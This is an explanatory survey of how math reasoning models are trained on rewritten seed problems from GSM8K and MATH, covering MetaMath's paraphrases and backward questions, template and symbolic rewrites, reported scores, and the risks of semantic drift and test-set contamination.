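# Training math reasoning models on rewritten questions, and the risks of drift and contamination

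## Seed problems, synthetic questions and how a model is trained on them

A math reasoning model is a language model that works through a math problem in writing, step by step, until it reaches an answer. Developers improve such a model by training it on problems with known answers. Good problems with answers are scarce, so developers take a small set of existing ones, called seed problems, and have another model rewrite them, perhaps in new words or with new numbers. Each new question is called a rewrite. A few thousand seed problems can yield hundreds of thousands of rewrites.

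The method has two risks. Drift occurs when rewriting changes a question's meaning, makes it unsolvable, leaves it with a wrong answer, or makes the whole set less varied. Contamination occurs when the training data includes questions, word for word or altered, from the test later used to grade the model.

### Why developers make new problems

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that a well-educated student can solve hundreds of word problems in a day but would find it very hard to invent varied and instructive ones.

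OpenAI paid people to write GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Freelancers wrote the first thousand problems, and the data-labelling company Surge AI helped to scale up the rest. A different worker then solved each problem, and the team repaired or discarded any on which the answers disagreed. A second check on a smaller sample still found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which the team took as its estimate of the share that remained broken or ambiguous. The team also gave the writers questions generated by GPT-3, which they could use, alter or ignore.

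The web holds far more problems than that, but most of them are no use for training as they are. In *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) gathered 643,374 problems from open collections of exams, contests and forum posts, plus one large set written by a model. They wanted problems with a single correct answer that a program can verify. The answer had to be a number or a formula, since no simple program can grade a proof, and they excluded multiple-choice questions because the answers are too easy to guess. They also removed duplicates and, for most of the collection, problems that neither of two Llama models could solve in repeated attempts. They acknowledge that this last filter surely removed some sound but difficult problems.

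That left 204,112 problems, of which 83,215 came from the model-written set. The roughly 490,000 problems written by people shrank to about 121,000, or one in four. The team then recovered another 47,010 by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which is a form of rewriting.

The shortage of problems has worsened since. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) describes a training method that needs a continual supply of checkable problems as models grow stronger, while good unused problems on the internet are running out. Rewriting existing problems is an easy way to get more. In *OpenMathInstruct-2* (2025), Toshniwal, Du and colleagues at NVIDIA used a large model to write 592,000 new questions modelled on fewer than 15,000 training problems, about forty for each. The approach is now common enough that *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the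 expansion of human seed problems as a family of methods.

### GSM8K and MATH

Most of the seeds come from two datasets. One is GSM8K, whose problems take two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the question is how many cookies each person gets. She bakes 4 × 24 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

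*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a harder dataset, MATH, with 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different groups of two he can choose. There is one group with two yellows and six with two different colours, so the answer is 7. Every solution in the dataset ends with its final answer in a marked box, in a fixed format, so a program can check a model's answer without a person reading the working. University students who tried twenty of the problems scored between 40% and 90%, and the student who scored 90% was a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

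GSM8K has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, and MATH has 7,500 and 5,000. Developers can use the training problems however they like, but they must not show the model the test problems before grading it. A model that has already seen a question may reproduce the answer from memory, and its score is then a poor measure of how well it would solve new problems.

Keeping the exact test questions out of the training data does not fully prevent contamination. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that earlier datasets contained many problems built on the same template, differing only in surface details, so a model could train on a near-copy of a test question even if no test question had leaked. They therefore told their writers not to reuse settings or templates, and ran similarity checks to catch those who did. Rewriting produces near-copies on purpose. This is harmless enough when the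 seed questions come from the training split, as they do in *MetaMath* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), but it is contamination when they come from the test split.

The split between training and test problems in MATH also varies. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues proposed a second division, with 12,000 problems for training and 500 for testing, and many developers now report scores on those 500, known as MATH-500. The larger training set includes 4,500 problems from the original test split, so a model trained on it can fairly be tested on MATH-500, but its score on the original 5,000 test problems would not be valid. Careful teams also set aside a validation set. Toshniwal and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems and used them to compare ways of making data, so that they did not tune their choices to the test.

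Neither dataset is difficult for the leading models any more. When GSM8K appeared, GPT-3 solved around 15% of it, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The first scores on MATH were between 3.0% and 6.9%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if the trend continued, a model would need about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%. Scores rose much faster than that. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) dates the first GSM8K score above 90% to roughly three years after the dataset's release and reports that OpenAI's o1 was almost perfect on MATH by December 2024. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer publish MATH-500 scores.

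People want small open models because they are cheap to run and can stay on a private machine, and these models still have room to improve on GSM8K and MATH. In *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations*, Yeo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved 69.75% of the GSM8K test and 50.91% of MATH-500. They drew their seeds from GSM8K and MATH and graded the trained model on test questions from the same two datasets, as is still usual in this field.

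### Teachers, students and two ways to train

The model in training is the student. The teacher is the model that writes the synthetic questions, solves them, or both. It is usually larger than the student, but a student can act as its own teacher. A stronger teacher does seem to help. Toshniwal and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter student on two sets of solutions, one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model and one from the student itself. Both sets had the same number of questions and the same number of solutions per question. The student reached 37.9% on the validation problems with the large teacher's solutions and 30.1% with its own. The researchers tentatively suggest that a weak model more often reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, which then goes into the training data. *Limite 1B* (2026), a recent report from November on a one-billion-parameter model, describes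 synthetic problems aimed at the student's weakest areas, with solutions from two much larger Qwen3.8 models.

In supervised fine-tuning, the student sees a question with a complete worked solution, and training adjusts the student's parameters to make each successive word of that solution more probable. The working matters as much as the answer. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its score on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The number of problems also matters, especially for weak models. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023, on increasing fractions of the GSM8K training split. The model scored 17.9% on the test after training on an eighth of the split, and each doubling added roughly five to eight points, up to 35.9% with the full split. Over the same range, a 70-billion-parameter model gained only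 about five points, from 57.8% to 63.2%.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need worked solutions. The student tries each problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the stored one, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Because it compares attempts at the same problem, the student learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. Yeo and colleagues used this method with only 1,500 GSM8K seed problems to raise their small model's score on the GSM8K test from 69.75% to 79.45%.

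The reward is also why Albalak and colleagues were so strict about which questions they kept. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns the same reward as sound reasoning. A wrong stored answer is worse, because the program then penalises every correct attempt. A rewritten question is therefore useful for training only if its new answer is correct.

Developers often combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. In training Limite 1B, the team found that the reward had stopped rising by the end of the second round of reinforcement learning, while the model was still weak in some areas of mathematics. They thought that reinforcement learning, in their setting, mostly strengthened what a model could already do, so they returned to short stages of supervised fine-tuning to teach it something new. Other developers leave out worked solutions. In *Question Begets Question*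 (2026), the teacher, GPT-5-mini, writes new competition problems for a 7-billion-parameter student over twenty rounds, and the student trains only on the questions and final answers.

### Many solutions to the same question

Before anyone had much success with rewriting questions, developers collected extra solutions to the questions they already had. An early example is *STaR* (2022), in which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to solve the training problems step by step. They kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on those, and repeated the process with the improved model. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 10.7%, compared with 5.8% when they fine-tuned the model to state answers directly. Problems the model could not solve added no training data, so they showed it the correct answers to those problems and asked for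 derivations, but this accounted for only 0.6 points of the gain on GSM8K. The final model had trained on less than a third of the available problems.

Yuan and colleagues simplified the recipe and ran it at scale. They fine-tuned a model on the GSM8K training split, then had it attempt every training question 100 times. They discarded attempts with a wrong final answer or faulty arithmetic, then kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. In one question, Weng earns $12 an hour babysitting and worked 50 minutes yesterday. Five different solutions to it remained, all ending in $10. One finds the pay per minute, 20 cents, and multiplies by 50. Another converts 50 minutes to 0.8333 of an hour and multiplies by 12, and a third does the whole calculation in one line. A fourth computes the 20 cents correctly but calls it her hourly pay, an error the filter missed because it checks only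 the numbers.

Training on extra solutions raised LLaMA-7B's score on the GSM8K test from 35.9% to 41.7% when the model had sampled them itself, and to 49.3% when the team pooled solutions from four models. But of LLaMA-7B's 100 attempts per question, an average of 53 were right, and only about five of those were distinct. A 33-billion-parameter model got 89 right, with fewer than three distinct, and its score did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after). The larger model had largely memorised the training solutions and kept repeating them. Each question has a limited number of distinct solutions, and Yuan and colleagues note that sampling more of them never produces a new question.

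One team tried to produce new questions by starting from a wrong solution and finding the question it would have answered. In one example, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. The student model misread this as 15% but otherwise reasoned sensibly, so its solution would be correct for a house whose value rose by 15%. The team trained a LLaMA model to write questions to fit such solutions and added the results to the training data. The student did worse than it had with the original problems alone. Some of the solutions made no sense for any question, and some of the new questions did not match their solutions. Later in 2023, Yu and colleagues used a much stronger model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to rewrite the seed questions instead of working from a student's mistakes, and got large gains.

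## MetaMath: rewriting a question forwards and backwards

In September 2023, Yu and colleagues released MetaMath, a set of three LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on MetaMathQA, a dataset of 395,000 questions with worked solutions, all made from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. They called the technique question bootstrapping. Some of the new questions paraphrase the original problems. Others work backwards, giving the answer and asking for one of the numbers that led to it.

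### Four operations on one problem

One GSM8K problem illustrates the whole method. James buys 5 packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, and beef costs $5.50 a pound. How much did he pay? The packs weigh 5 × 4 = 20 pounds, so he paid 20 × $5.50 = $110.

The first operation keeps the question unchanged and collects new solutions to it, as Yuan and colleagues had done, but it gets them from a stronger outside model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo solves the beef problem repeatedly, and a program keeps only the solutions whose final answer is 110.

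In symbols, q<sub>i</sub> is the i-th seed question and a<sub>i</sub><sup>⋆</sup> is its known answer. The teacher's j-th solution is r<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>, and it ends in the answer a<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>. The first part of the dataset contains every triple that passes the check:

D<sub>AnsAug</sub> = { (q<sub>i</sub>, r<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>, a<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>) : a<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> = a<sub>i</sub><sup>⋆</sup> }

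The second operation is a paraphrase. The prompt shows the teacher eight questions, each with a reworded version, and then the seed. For the beef problem the teacher packed all the facts into one sentence, which begins "What is the total amount that James paid". The numbers and the answer stay the same. Checking every paraphrase by hand would have taken too long, so the teacher solved each one and the program kept it only if the answer came out at 110. If q̂ is the paraphrase, r̂ its solution and â the answer, the second part is:

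D<sub>rephrase</sub> = { (q̂<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>, r̂<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>, â<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>) : â<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> = a<sub>i</sub><sup>⋆</sup> }

GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 76.30% of the paraphrases and 80.74% of the original questions, and the team took the similar rates as a sign that the paraphrases were sound.

The other two operations produce backward questions. Both replace a number in the seed with x (here, the 5), state the answer and ask for x. In self-verification, a technique from Weng and colleagues, the teacher turns the question and its answer into a plain statement, so the beef problem now ends with "He paid 110. What is the value of unknown variable x?" FOBAR, short for forward-backward reasoning, keeps the question's original wording, with x in place of the 5, and appends a fixed sentence that gives the answer as 110 and asks for x. Either way, the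 beef weighs 4x pounds and costs 5.50 × 4x = 22x dollars, so 22x = 110 and x = 5.

Backward questions began as a way to check answers. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of finding the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. A model that tried this 40 times answered 23 on 24 attempts and 21 on the other 16, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The researchers then hid the 69 and asked the model to recover it from each candidate answer. It recovered 69 in all ten attempts when given 21, but answered 75 every time when given 23, which showed that 23 was wrong. All seven researchers also worked on MetaMath, which used the same kind of question as training material.

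FOBAR's fixed sentence looks clumsy, but it avoids the mistakes that Jiang and colleagues found a model can make when it turns a question into a statement. Writing a natural reversed question from scratch is harder still. In *GSM-Plus*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to reverse GSM8K questions in its own words, and only 29.76% of the results passed a human check, compared with 97.49% of GPT-4's paraphrases.

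### The right answer to a backward question

Yu and colleagues define the self-verification set with the same condition as before:

D<sub>SV</sub> = { (q̃<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>, r̃<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>, ã<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>) : ã<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> = a<sub>i</sub><sup>⋆</sup> }

The FOBAR set has the same form. Taken literally, this condition is wrong. In the beef problem a<sup>⋆</sup> is 110, so the filter would keep solutions that end in 110 and discard those that end in 5, the hidden number. The condition should be ã<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> = v<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup>, where v<sub>i</sub><sup>(j)</sup> is the number that x replaced. The mistake is almost certainly only in the notation, since Yu and colleagues end their own worked examples with x = 5. Jiang and colleagues count a backward attempt as correct only when it recovers the hidden number. In *ReverseMath*,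 a later method built on the same idea, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that the new answer is the masked value.

So a backward question is an answer-changing rewrite whose answer is already known, provided the hidden number can be worked out from the rest of the question. Hiding the price in the beef problem gives 20x = 110 and x = 5.5, and hiding the weight gives 27.5x = 110 and x = 4. But Zhao and colleagues note that hiding a number that plays no part in the calculation, such as a date or an identifier, can make the problem unsolvable.

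Supervised fine-tuning also needs a worked solution, and GPT-3.5-Turbo was not good at writing them for backward questions. In *Fill in the Blank* (2023), it solved only 35.67% of backward GSM8K questions when prompted to reason step by step. The filter removes the failed solutions, but presumably also skews the remaining backward questions towards easier ones.

### The dataset and the scores

MetaMathQA is the union of the four sets:

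| Seeds | New solutions | Paraphrases | Self-verification | FOBAR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 |
| MATH | 75,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 155,000 |
| Both | 155,000 | 130,000 | 55,000 | 55,000 | 395,000 |

That is about 32 examples per GSM8K seed and 21 per MATH seed. About two in five pair an unchanged question with a new solution. There may be fewer backward questions because they are difficult for the teacher, though the team gives no reason for the proportions.

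The student trains on all of this by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in three passes through the data. Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise the sum, over all examples, of log P(r | q; θ), the log-probability of a solution r given its question q. Every solution gives its final answer after the phrase "The answer is:", so that a program can find it when grading the student.

The table below gives accuracy on GSM8K, then MATH. WizardMath, a competing model from August 2023, was trained on questions that a model had rewritten into new ones, and also with reinforcement learning.

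| Training | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, no fine-tuning | 14.6 / 2.5 | 28.7 / 3.9 | 56.8 / 13.5 |
| GSM8K seeds only | 41.6 / – | 50.0 / – | – |
| Extra solutions to the seeds | 50.3 / – | 54.8 / – | 64.8 / – |
| WizardMath | 54.9 / 10.7 | 63.9 / 14.0 | 81.6 / 22.7 |
| MetaMath | 66.5 / 19.8 | 72.3 / 22.4 | 82.3 / 26.6 |

The gains at 7 billion parameters are large, though on MATH they are a little smaller than the headline figure. Yu and colleagues report a lead of 8.7 points over the best earlier open model of that size, but their final results also include Code-LLaMA, a LLaMA-2 model trained further on computer code, which scored 13.0% on MATH. The lead over Code-LLaMA is 6.8 points.

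MetaMath's advantage over WizardMath on GSM8K also shrinks as the models grow, from 11.6 points at 7B to 0.7 at 70B. The team trained the largest model with QLoRA, a lower-memory method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and this may have hurt its performance. The 70B model still scored slightly higher on GSM8K than its teacher, which scored 80.8%. A student can outscore its teacher in this setup because the filter keeps only the teacher's successful attempts. On MATH, the teacher scored higher, 34.1% to 26.6%.

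Another team, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), came close to the main result in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, a study of memory-efficient training methods. Their best LLaMA-2-7B model fine-tuned on MetaMathQA reached 64.2% on GSM8K, 2.3 points below the original result, a gap they attribute to small differences in training settings. Training on MetaMathQA also raised the GSM8K score of Mistral-7B, a stronger open model, from 52.2% to 77.7%.

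### Where the gain comes from

Yu and colleagues measured how much each operation contributes with an ablation, an experiment that trains the model several times with parts of the data left out. The first two columns show GSM8K scores after training only on data made from GSM8K, so the full method reaches 64.4% here instead of 66.5%. The last column shows MATH scores after training only on data made from MATH.

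| Training data | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | MATH, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 41.6 | 50.9 | 4.7 |
| New solutions | 59.6 | 66.0 | 12.9 |
| Paraphrases | 59.7 | 67.5 | 12.4 |
| New solutions and paraphrases | 60.6 | 68.1 | 15.3 |
| All four operations | 64.4 | 72.3 | 17.7 |

Paraphrasing questions worked about as well as finding new solutions to them, but the ablation does not separate the two effects. Every paraphrase comes with a new solution from GPT-3.5-Turbo, because the teacher has to solve the paraphrase before the filter can check it. The students in the second and third rows therefore both trained on many GPT-3.5-Turbo solutions. For the 7B model, the rewording added 0.1 points on GSM8K, which is one test question out of 1,319. A direct test of paraphrasing would pair the reworded questions with the seeds' original solutions, and the ablation has no such run.

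Training the 7B model on both sets together raised its GSM8K score by one more point, or 13 questions, which could easily be chance. On MATH, the combined set scored 2.4 points higher than new solutions alone. The paraphrases may have helped there, but the gain may also come from the combined set being larger.

The evidence for backward questions is stronger. Adding them raised the scores by 3.8, 4.2 and 2.4 points across the three columns. The extra data could again explain the gains, since the GSM8K set grew from 160,000 to 240,000 examples, but here the team has a control. Starting from 80,000 new-solution examples, they added 20,000 examples of one kind at a time. More new solutions raised the score by 0.1 points, paraphrases by 0.4, FOBAR questions by 2.3 and self-verification questions by 2.6. Yu and colleagues link the size of these gains to how much the added data differs from what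 the set already contains.

The MetaMath team also ran a small experiment on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 2, 3, 4 and 12, for instance, one solution is (2 × 3 − 4) × 12. The backward version swaps 24 with one of the four numbers, so the player might have to make 2 from 24, 3, 4 and 12. The team trained one LLaMA-2-7B model on 6,052 new solutions to ordinary puzzles, and a second on a mixture of the same size that included 2,052 backward puzzles. The first model solved 10.2% of the ordinary test puzzles and the second 12.0%. When the test also included backward puzzles, the scores were 3.0% and 8.1%. All of these scores are low, but the second model's advantage cannot come from having more data.

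### A test made of backward questions

Yu and colleagues built a second test of 1,270 backward questions by applying self-verification and FOBAR to the GSM8K test questions. Models trained only on the seeds, on extra solutions or by the WizardMath method all did much worse on these than on ordinary GSM8K. MetaMath scored clearly higher than they did on both tests.

In one question, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and x% of that amount of white fibre, for a total of 3 bolts, so x is 50. The model trained on the seeds wrote 2 × x% = 3, which leaves out the blue fibre, and answered 60. MetaMath wrote 2 + 2x/100 = 3 and solved it.

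This test somewhat favors MetaMath. Its questions have the same two formats, down to the wording about the unknown variable x, as 80,000 of MetaMath's GSM8K training examples, while the rival models had never trained on questions in this form. Some of MetaMath's lead could come from familiarity with the format, and the test cannot separate this from better reverse reasoning. *GSM-Plus* is a fairer check because its reversed questions ask in ordinary words for the missing quantity, such as the price of one egg. Li, Cui and colleagues found that every model they tested, including MetaMath, still lost a notable share of its accuracy on those questions.

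Stronger models have mostly closed this gap, with no documented training on MetaMath's formats. Zhao and colleagues compared original and reversed GSM8K questions across twenty open models. Mistral-7B scored 28.2% on the original questions and 19.0% on the reversed ones, and Llama3.1-8B fell from 52.1% to 41.4%. But Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% and 91.2%, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 96.6% and 96.5%.

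### Wrong solutions and one dataset too many

In one side experiment, the MetaMath team trained LLaMA-2-7B on 7,473 incorrect solutions from GPT-3.5-Turbo, matching the number of GSM8K training problems. This model scored 43.6% on the test, compared with 41.6% for a model trained on the original problems with their correct, human-written solutions. Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct solutions gave 52.2%.

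The researchers suggest that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain steps worth copying. In one of their examples, a contestant must beat last year's winner, who ate 84 ounces of hamburger, and each hamburger weighs 4 ounces. The solution correctly divides 84 by 4 to get 21 but stops there, which would only tie with the winner. The correct answer is 22. The experiment also suggests that much of the improvement comes from the style of the teacher's solutions, regardless of how the questions are changed.

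In the second experiment, the team added about 47,000 examples from Yuan and colleagues, whose solutions came from fine-tuned LLaMA models. Accuracy fell at every size of MetaMathQA they tried, from 20,000 to 100,000 examples. Yu and colleagues conclude only that more data does not always help. The experiment also shows that adding correct solutions can lower accuracy, but the added solutions differed from MetaMathQA's in both quality and layout, so it's unclear which difference caused the drop.

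### Is a question one view of something deeper?

Yu and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a question "represents merely a single view of the underlying meta-knowledge". The knowledge behind the beef problem is that the total cost equals packs times weight times price. The seed question gives the three factors and asks for the total. A paraphrase asks for the same thing in other words, and a backward question gives the total and two factors and asks for the third. A student who has seen several views should learn how the four quantities are related, not just how to answer one type of question.

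The results partly support this argument. As it predicts, backward questions help when the amount of data is held equal. Paraphrases are also views, but they add little beyond their new solutions. A likely reason is that paraphrasing trains a skill the students largely had already. *GSM-Plus* found that most models, including many that had no training on paraphrases, coped well with reworded questions.

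If MetaMath had learned the relations, it should also cope with other changes to a question. *GSM-Plus* contains eight altered versions of each GSM8K test question, with changes such as new numbers, an extra step, an irrelevant detail or a missing fact. The 7B MetaMath model scored 66.72% on the originals and 44.35% on the altered versions, losing 33.5% of its accuracy. LLaMA-2-7B without fine-tuning lost 39.5%, and other math models built on it lost between 35.4% and 39.2%, so MetaMath was only slightly steadier than the rest. People did slightly better on the altered questions than on the originals. The missing-fact questions account for part of MetaMath's drop, since they have no answer and MetaMathQA has no examples that teach a model to point that out. Without them, MetaMath scored 48.95%, still far below its 66.72% on the originals.

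How well the training transfers depends on which dataset supplies the seed questions. The 7B student trained on data made from MATH scored 34.6% on GSM8K, compared with 13.8% after training on the MATH seeds alone. Applying all four operations to GSM8K raised the MATH score only from 3.0% to 5.7%. In *MuggleMath*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023) rewrote the same two seed sets in different ways and found weak transfer in both directions. They conclude that the seeds need to cover more subjects. Rewriting can show a student more sides of the knowledge in a seed, but grade-school arithmetic doesn't contain the algebra and geometry that MATH requires.

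MetaMath transferred better to a different kind of task. On the questions with numerical answers in DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the 7B MetaMath model scored 37.1%, compared with 31.5% for WizardMath and 25.8% for the model trained only on the seeds. Yu and colleagues cite this as evidence that their gains extend beyond GSM8K and MATH.

They also admit that they do not know why the data works so well, and they offer a second explanation that has nothing to do with views. They measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model, and found that MetaMathQA was much less surprising to a partly trained LLaMA-2-7B than GSM8K's own solutions. The teacher's prose may be easier to learn from, which would fit the large gain from new solutions alone and the odd success of wrong solutions.

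Later researchers have kept using the backward half of the method. *Construting Reverse Thinking* (September 2026) reports an average gain of at least 1.8% over other models of about 1.5 billion parameters after training on backward reasoning. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four small models on 1,000 GSM8K problems, adding either a reversed version or a duplicate of each problem so that the amount of data was the same. Across six tests, training with the reversed problems gave higher scores in 17 of 24 cases by their count, usually by a point or two. The gains were clearest on harder tests. On GSM8K, three of the four models did slightly better with the duplicates.

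## Other ways to rewrite a problem, and where the new answer comes from

MetaMath's paraphrases change only a question's wording, and its backward questions swap a known quantity with the unknown one. Other methods change more of a word problem, which has a wording, a story, numbers, solution steps and an underlying skill. In the beef problem, the story is James's purchase, the numbers are 5, 4 and 5.50, the steps are two multiplications, and the skill is finding a cost from an amount and a unit price. A rewrite can replace any of these, and the loosest keep only the skill.

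The source of a rewritten question's answer depends on what the rewrite keeps from the seed question. If the numbers and steps stay the same, the answer is still the seed's, $110. If only the numbers change, a program can repeat the steps with the new numbers. For example, 6 packs of 3 pounds at $4 a pound cost 6 × 3 × 4 = $72. If the steps change, a teacher model usually has to solve the new question, and its answer may be wrong.

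### A new story or an irrelevant sentence

A rewrite can change the beef to paint and keep the numbers. A garage buys 5 tins that hold 4 litres each, at $5.50 a litre, and the bill is still $110. A rewrite can also keep James's beef and add that he drove 12 miles to the shop, which has no effect on the price. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward et al., 2026) uses both kinds of rewrite in reinforcement learning. In one of its seed problems, a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across, so covering the whole city takes 8 × 256 = 2,048 minutes. One rewrite turns this into a scientific experiment and changes the miles to kilometres. Another adds a sentence about the fog creeping over the rooftops. Both keep 2,048 as the stored answer, although the first now describes an experimental field 72 kilometres wide.

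They also used a third kind of rewrite, which changes the mathematics. The fog bank now starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slows uniformly to half that speed by the far edge of the city. With this kind of rewrite, the model that writes the question must also solve it, and here it gave 384 minutes. That is right if the speed falls steadily over time, but the question could also mean that it falls steadily over distance, in which case the crossing takes about 399 minutes.

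The student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote all these rewrites during training. The seed questions came from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of GSM8K questions with blanks for the names and numbers. The system sorts questions by setting, such as economic or recreational, looks for a setting with few useful questions, and has the model rewrite a good question to fit it. The system keeps a rewrite only if its wording differs enough from the original and the model solves it sometimes but not always.

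The table gives the student's accuracy before training, after training on the seed templates with fresh numbers, and after training on rewrites. The two harder tests add one or two clauses to each GSM-Symbolic question.

| Training | GSM-Symbolic | One added clause | Two added clauses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Fresh numbers only | 85.4 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
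| New stories | 94.1 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| New stories, irrelevant sentences and changed mathematics | 94.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

The gains in the first two columns are well outside the margin of error of about one point, but those tests come from the same collection as the seeds. On MATH-500, the best result beats the untrained student by 1.6 points with a margin of error of about four, so the gain could easily be chance. The team never trained on irrelevant sentences alone, so their separate effect is unknown.

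Most surprisingly, training on questions with new numbers made the student model worse. Röpke and colleagues suspect that the model's developers had already trained it carefully, and that more training on basic questions disrupted the balance of that earlier training.

### New numbers from a template or a program

The simplest way to change a problem's numbers is to fill in the blanks of a template. *LPDS* (2026) describes a symbolic template as one that captures a problem's logical structure, so that its versions differ in wording and values but share the same reasoning. A template for the beef problem might read "[name] buys [n] packs of [item] that weigh [w] pounds each, at [p] dollars a pound", with the answer n × w × p. If n = 6, w = 3 and p = 4, the answer is $72.

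Templates can produce millions of questions. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) describes TemplateGSM, for which GPT-4 wrote 7,473 templates, the same as the number of GSM8K training problems. Software then filled in each template a thousand times, making about 7.47 million questions. In one question, Rosy Plascencia sells 238 air fryers to her friends in April, at a yoga studio in Kentucky. The arithmetic works, but nothing in the process checks whether the story is plausible. All the questions from one template also use the same solution steps.

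Yeo and colleagues change the steps and still have a program compute the answer. GPT-5-mini translates the seed into a short program for SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra. For the beef problem, the program would set packs to 5, weight to 4 and price to 5.5, and multiply them. GPT-5-mini then edits the program. It might change the numbers to 6, 3 and 4 and make the last two packs half price. SymPy computes the answer, 4 × 12 + 2 × 6 = $60, and GPT-5-mini turns the edited program into a word problem, often with new characters and objects.

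The team made four rewrites of each of 1,500 GSM8K seeds and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter student on the 6,000 rewrites plus the seeds. They compared it with a student trained by the same reinforcement learning method on the seeds alone. The student trained with rewrites averaged 54.71% accuracy across seven tests, and the seeds-only student averaged 51.40%. About half a point of that gain comes from one more correct answer on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high-school contest with 30 problems a year. The largest gain was on *GSM-Plus*, the test of altered GSM8K questions, from 55.08% to 61.38%. The gain on MATH-500 was only 0.2 points, another sign that grade-school seeds do little for harder subjects.

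To test whether the symbolic step matters, the team also had GPT-5-mini rewrite the word problems directly and solve the new versions itself. The student averaged 52.60% with prompts tuned in the same way, and 53.27% with a simple instruction to modify the problem. The symbolic route was one to two points better. For a 3-billion-parameter student, which route scored higher depended on the training algorithm. With one of the two algorithms, the plain-language rewrites did better, 63.10% to 62.50%.

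An exact solver guarantees the correct answer to the program, but the student is given a version in words. If GPT-5-mini leaves out a condition when it writes that version, the stored answer belongs to a different question. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check every finished question and reported similar rates of valid problems from the symbolic and plain-language routes, so using the solver did not noticeably raise the share of usable questions. The symbolic route also works only for problems that translate reliably into symbols.

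A program can supply the intermediate values for a worked solution as well as the final answer. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) starts from programming-contest problems that already have correct code. A model removes the contest language and rewrites the underlying logic as a story based on educational texts. The system then chooses inputs that send the program down different branches and runs the code to get each answer. It also inserts probes that record intermediate values, and a model writes the worked solution around them.

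Qwen3-4B averaged 64.2% on four math tests before reinforcement learning on these questions and 69.0% after, while Qwen3-8B's average rose from 66.7% to 69.4%. About two-thirds of the smaller model's gain came from AIME problems, where its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 28.3%. The stories seem to matter, since the 4B model scored 77.0% on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, after fine-tuning on the story versions, compared with 43.9% after fine-tuning on the original contest problems.

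### Making the question harder

Evol-Instruct was an early method for writing harder questions, and *WizardMath* (2023) adapted it to mathematics. GPT-4 rewrote the GSM8K and MATH training questions in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's output. Two rounds made the questions easier, and three made them harder by adding constraints, making them more concrete or requiring more reasoning.

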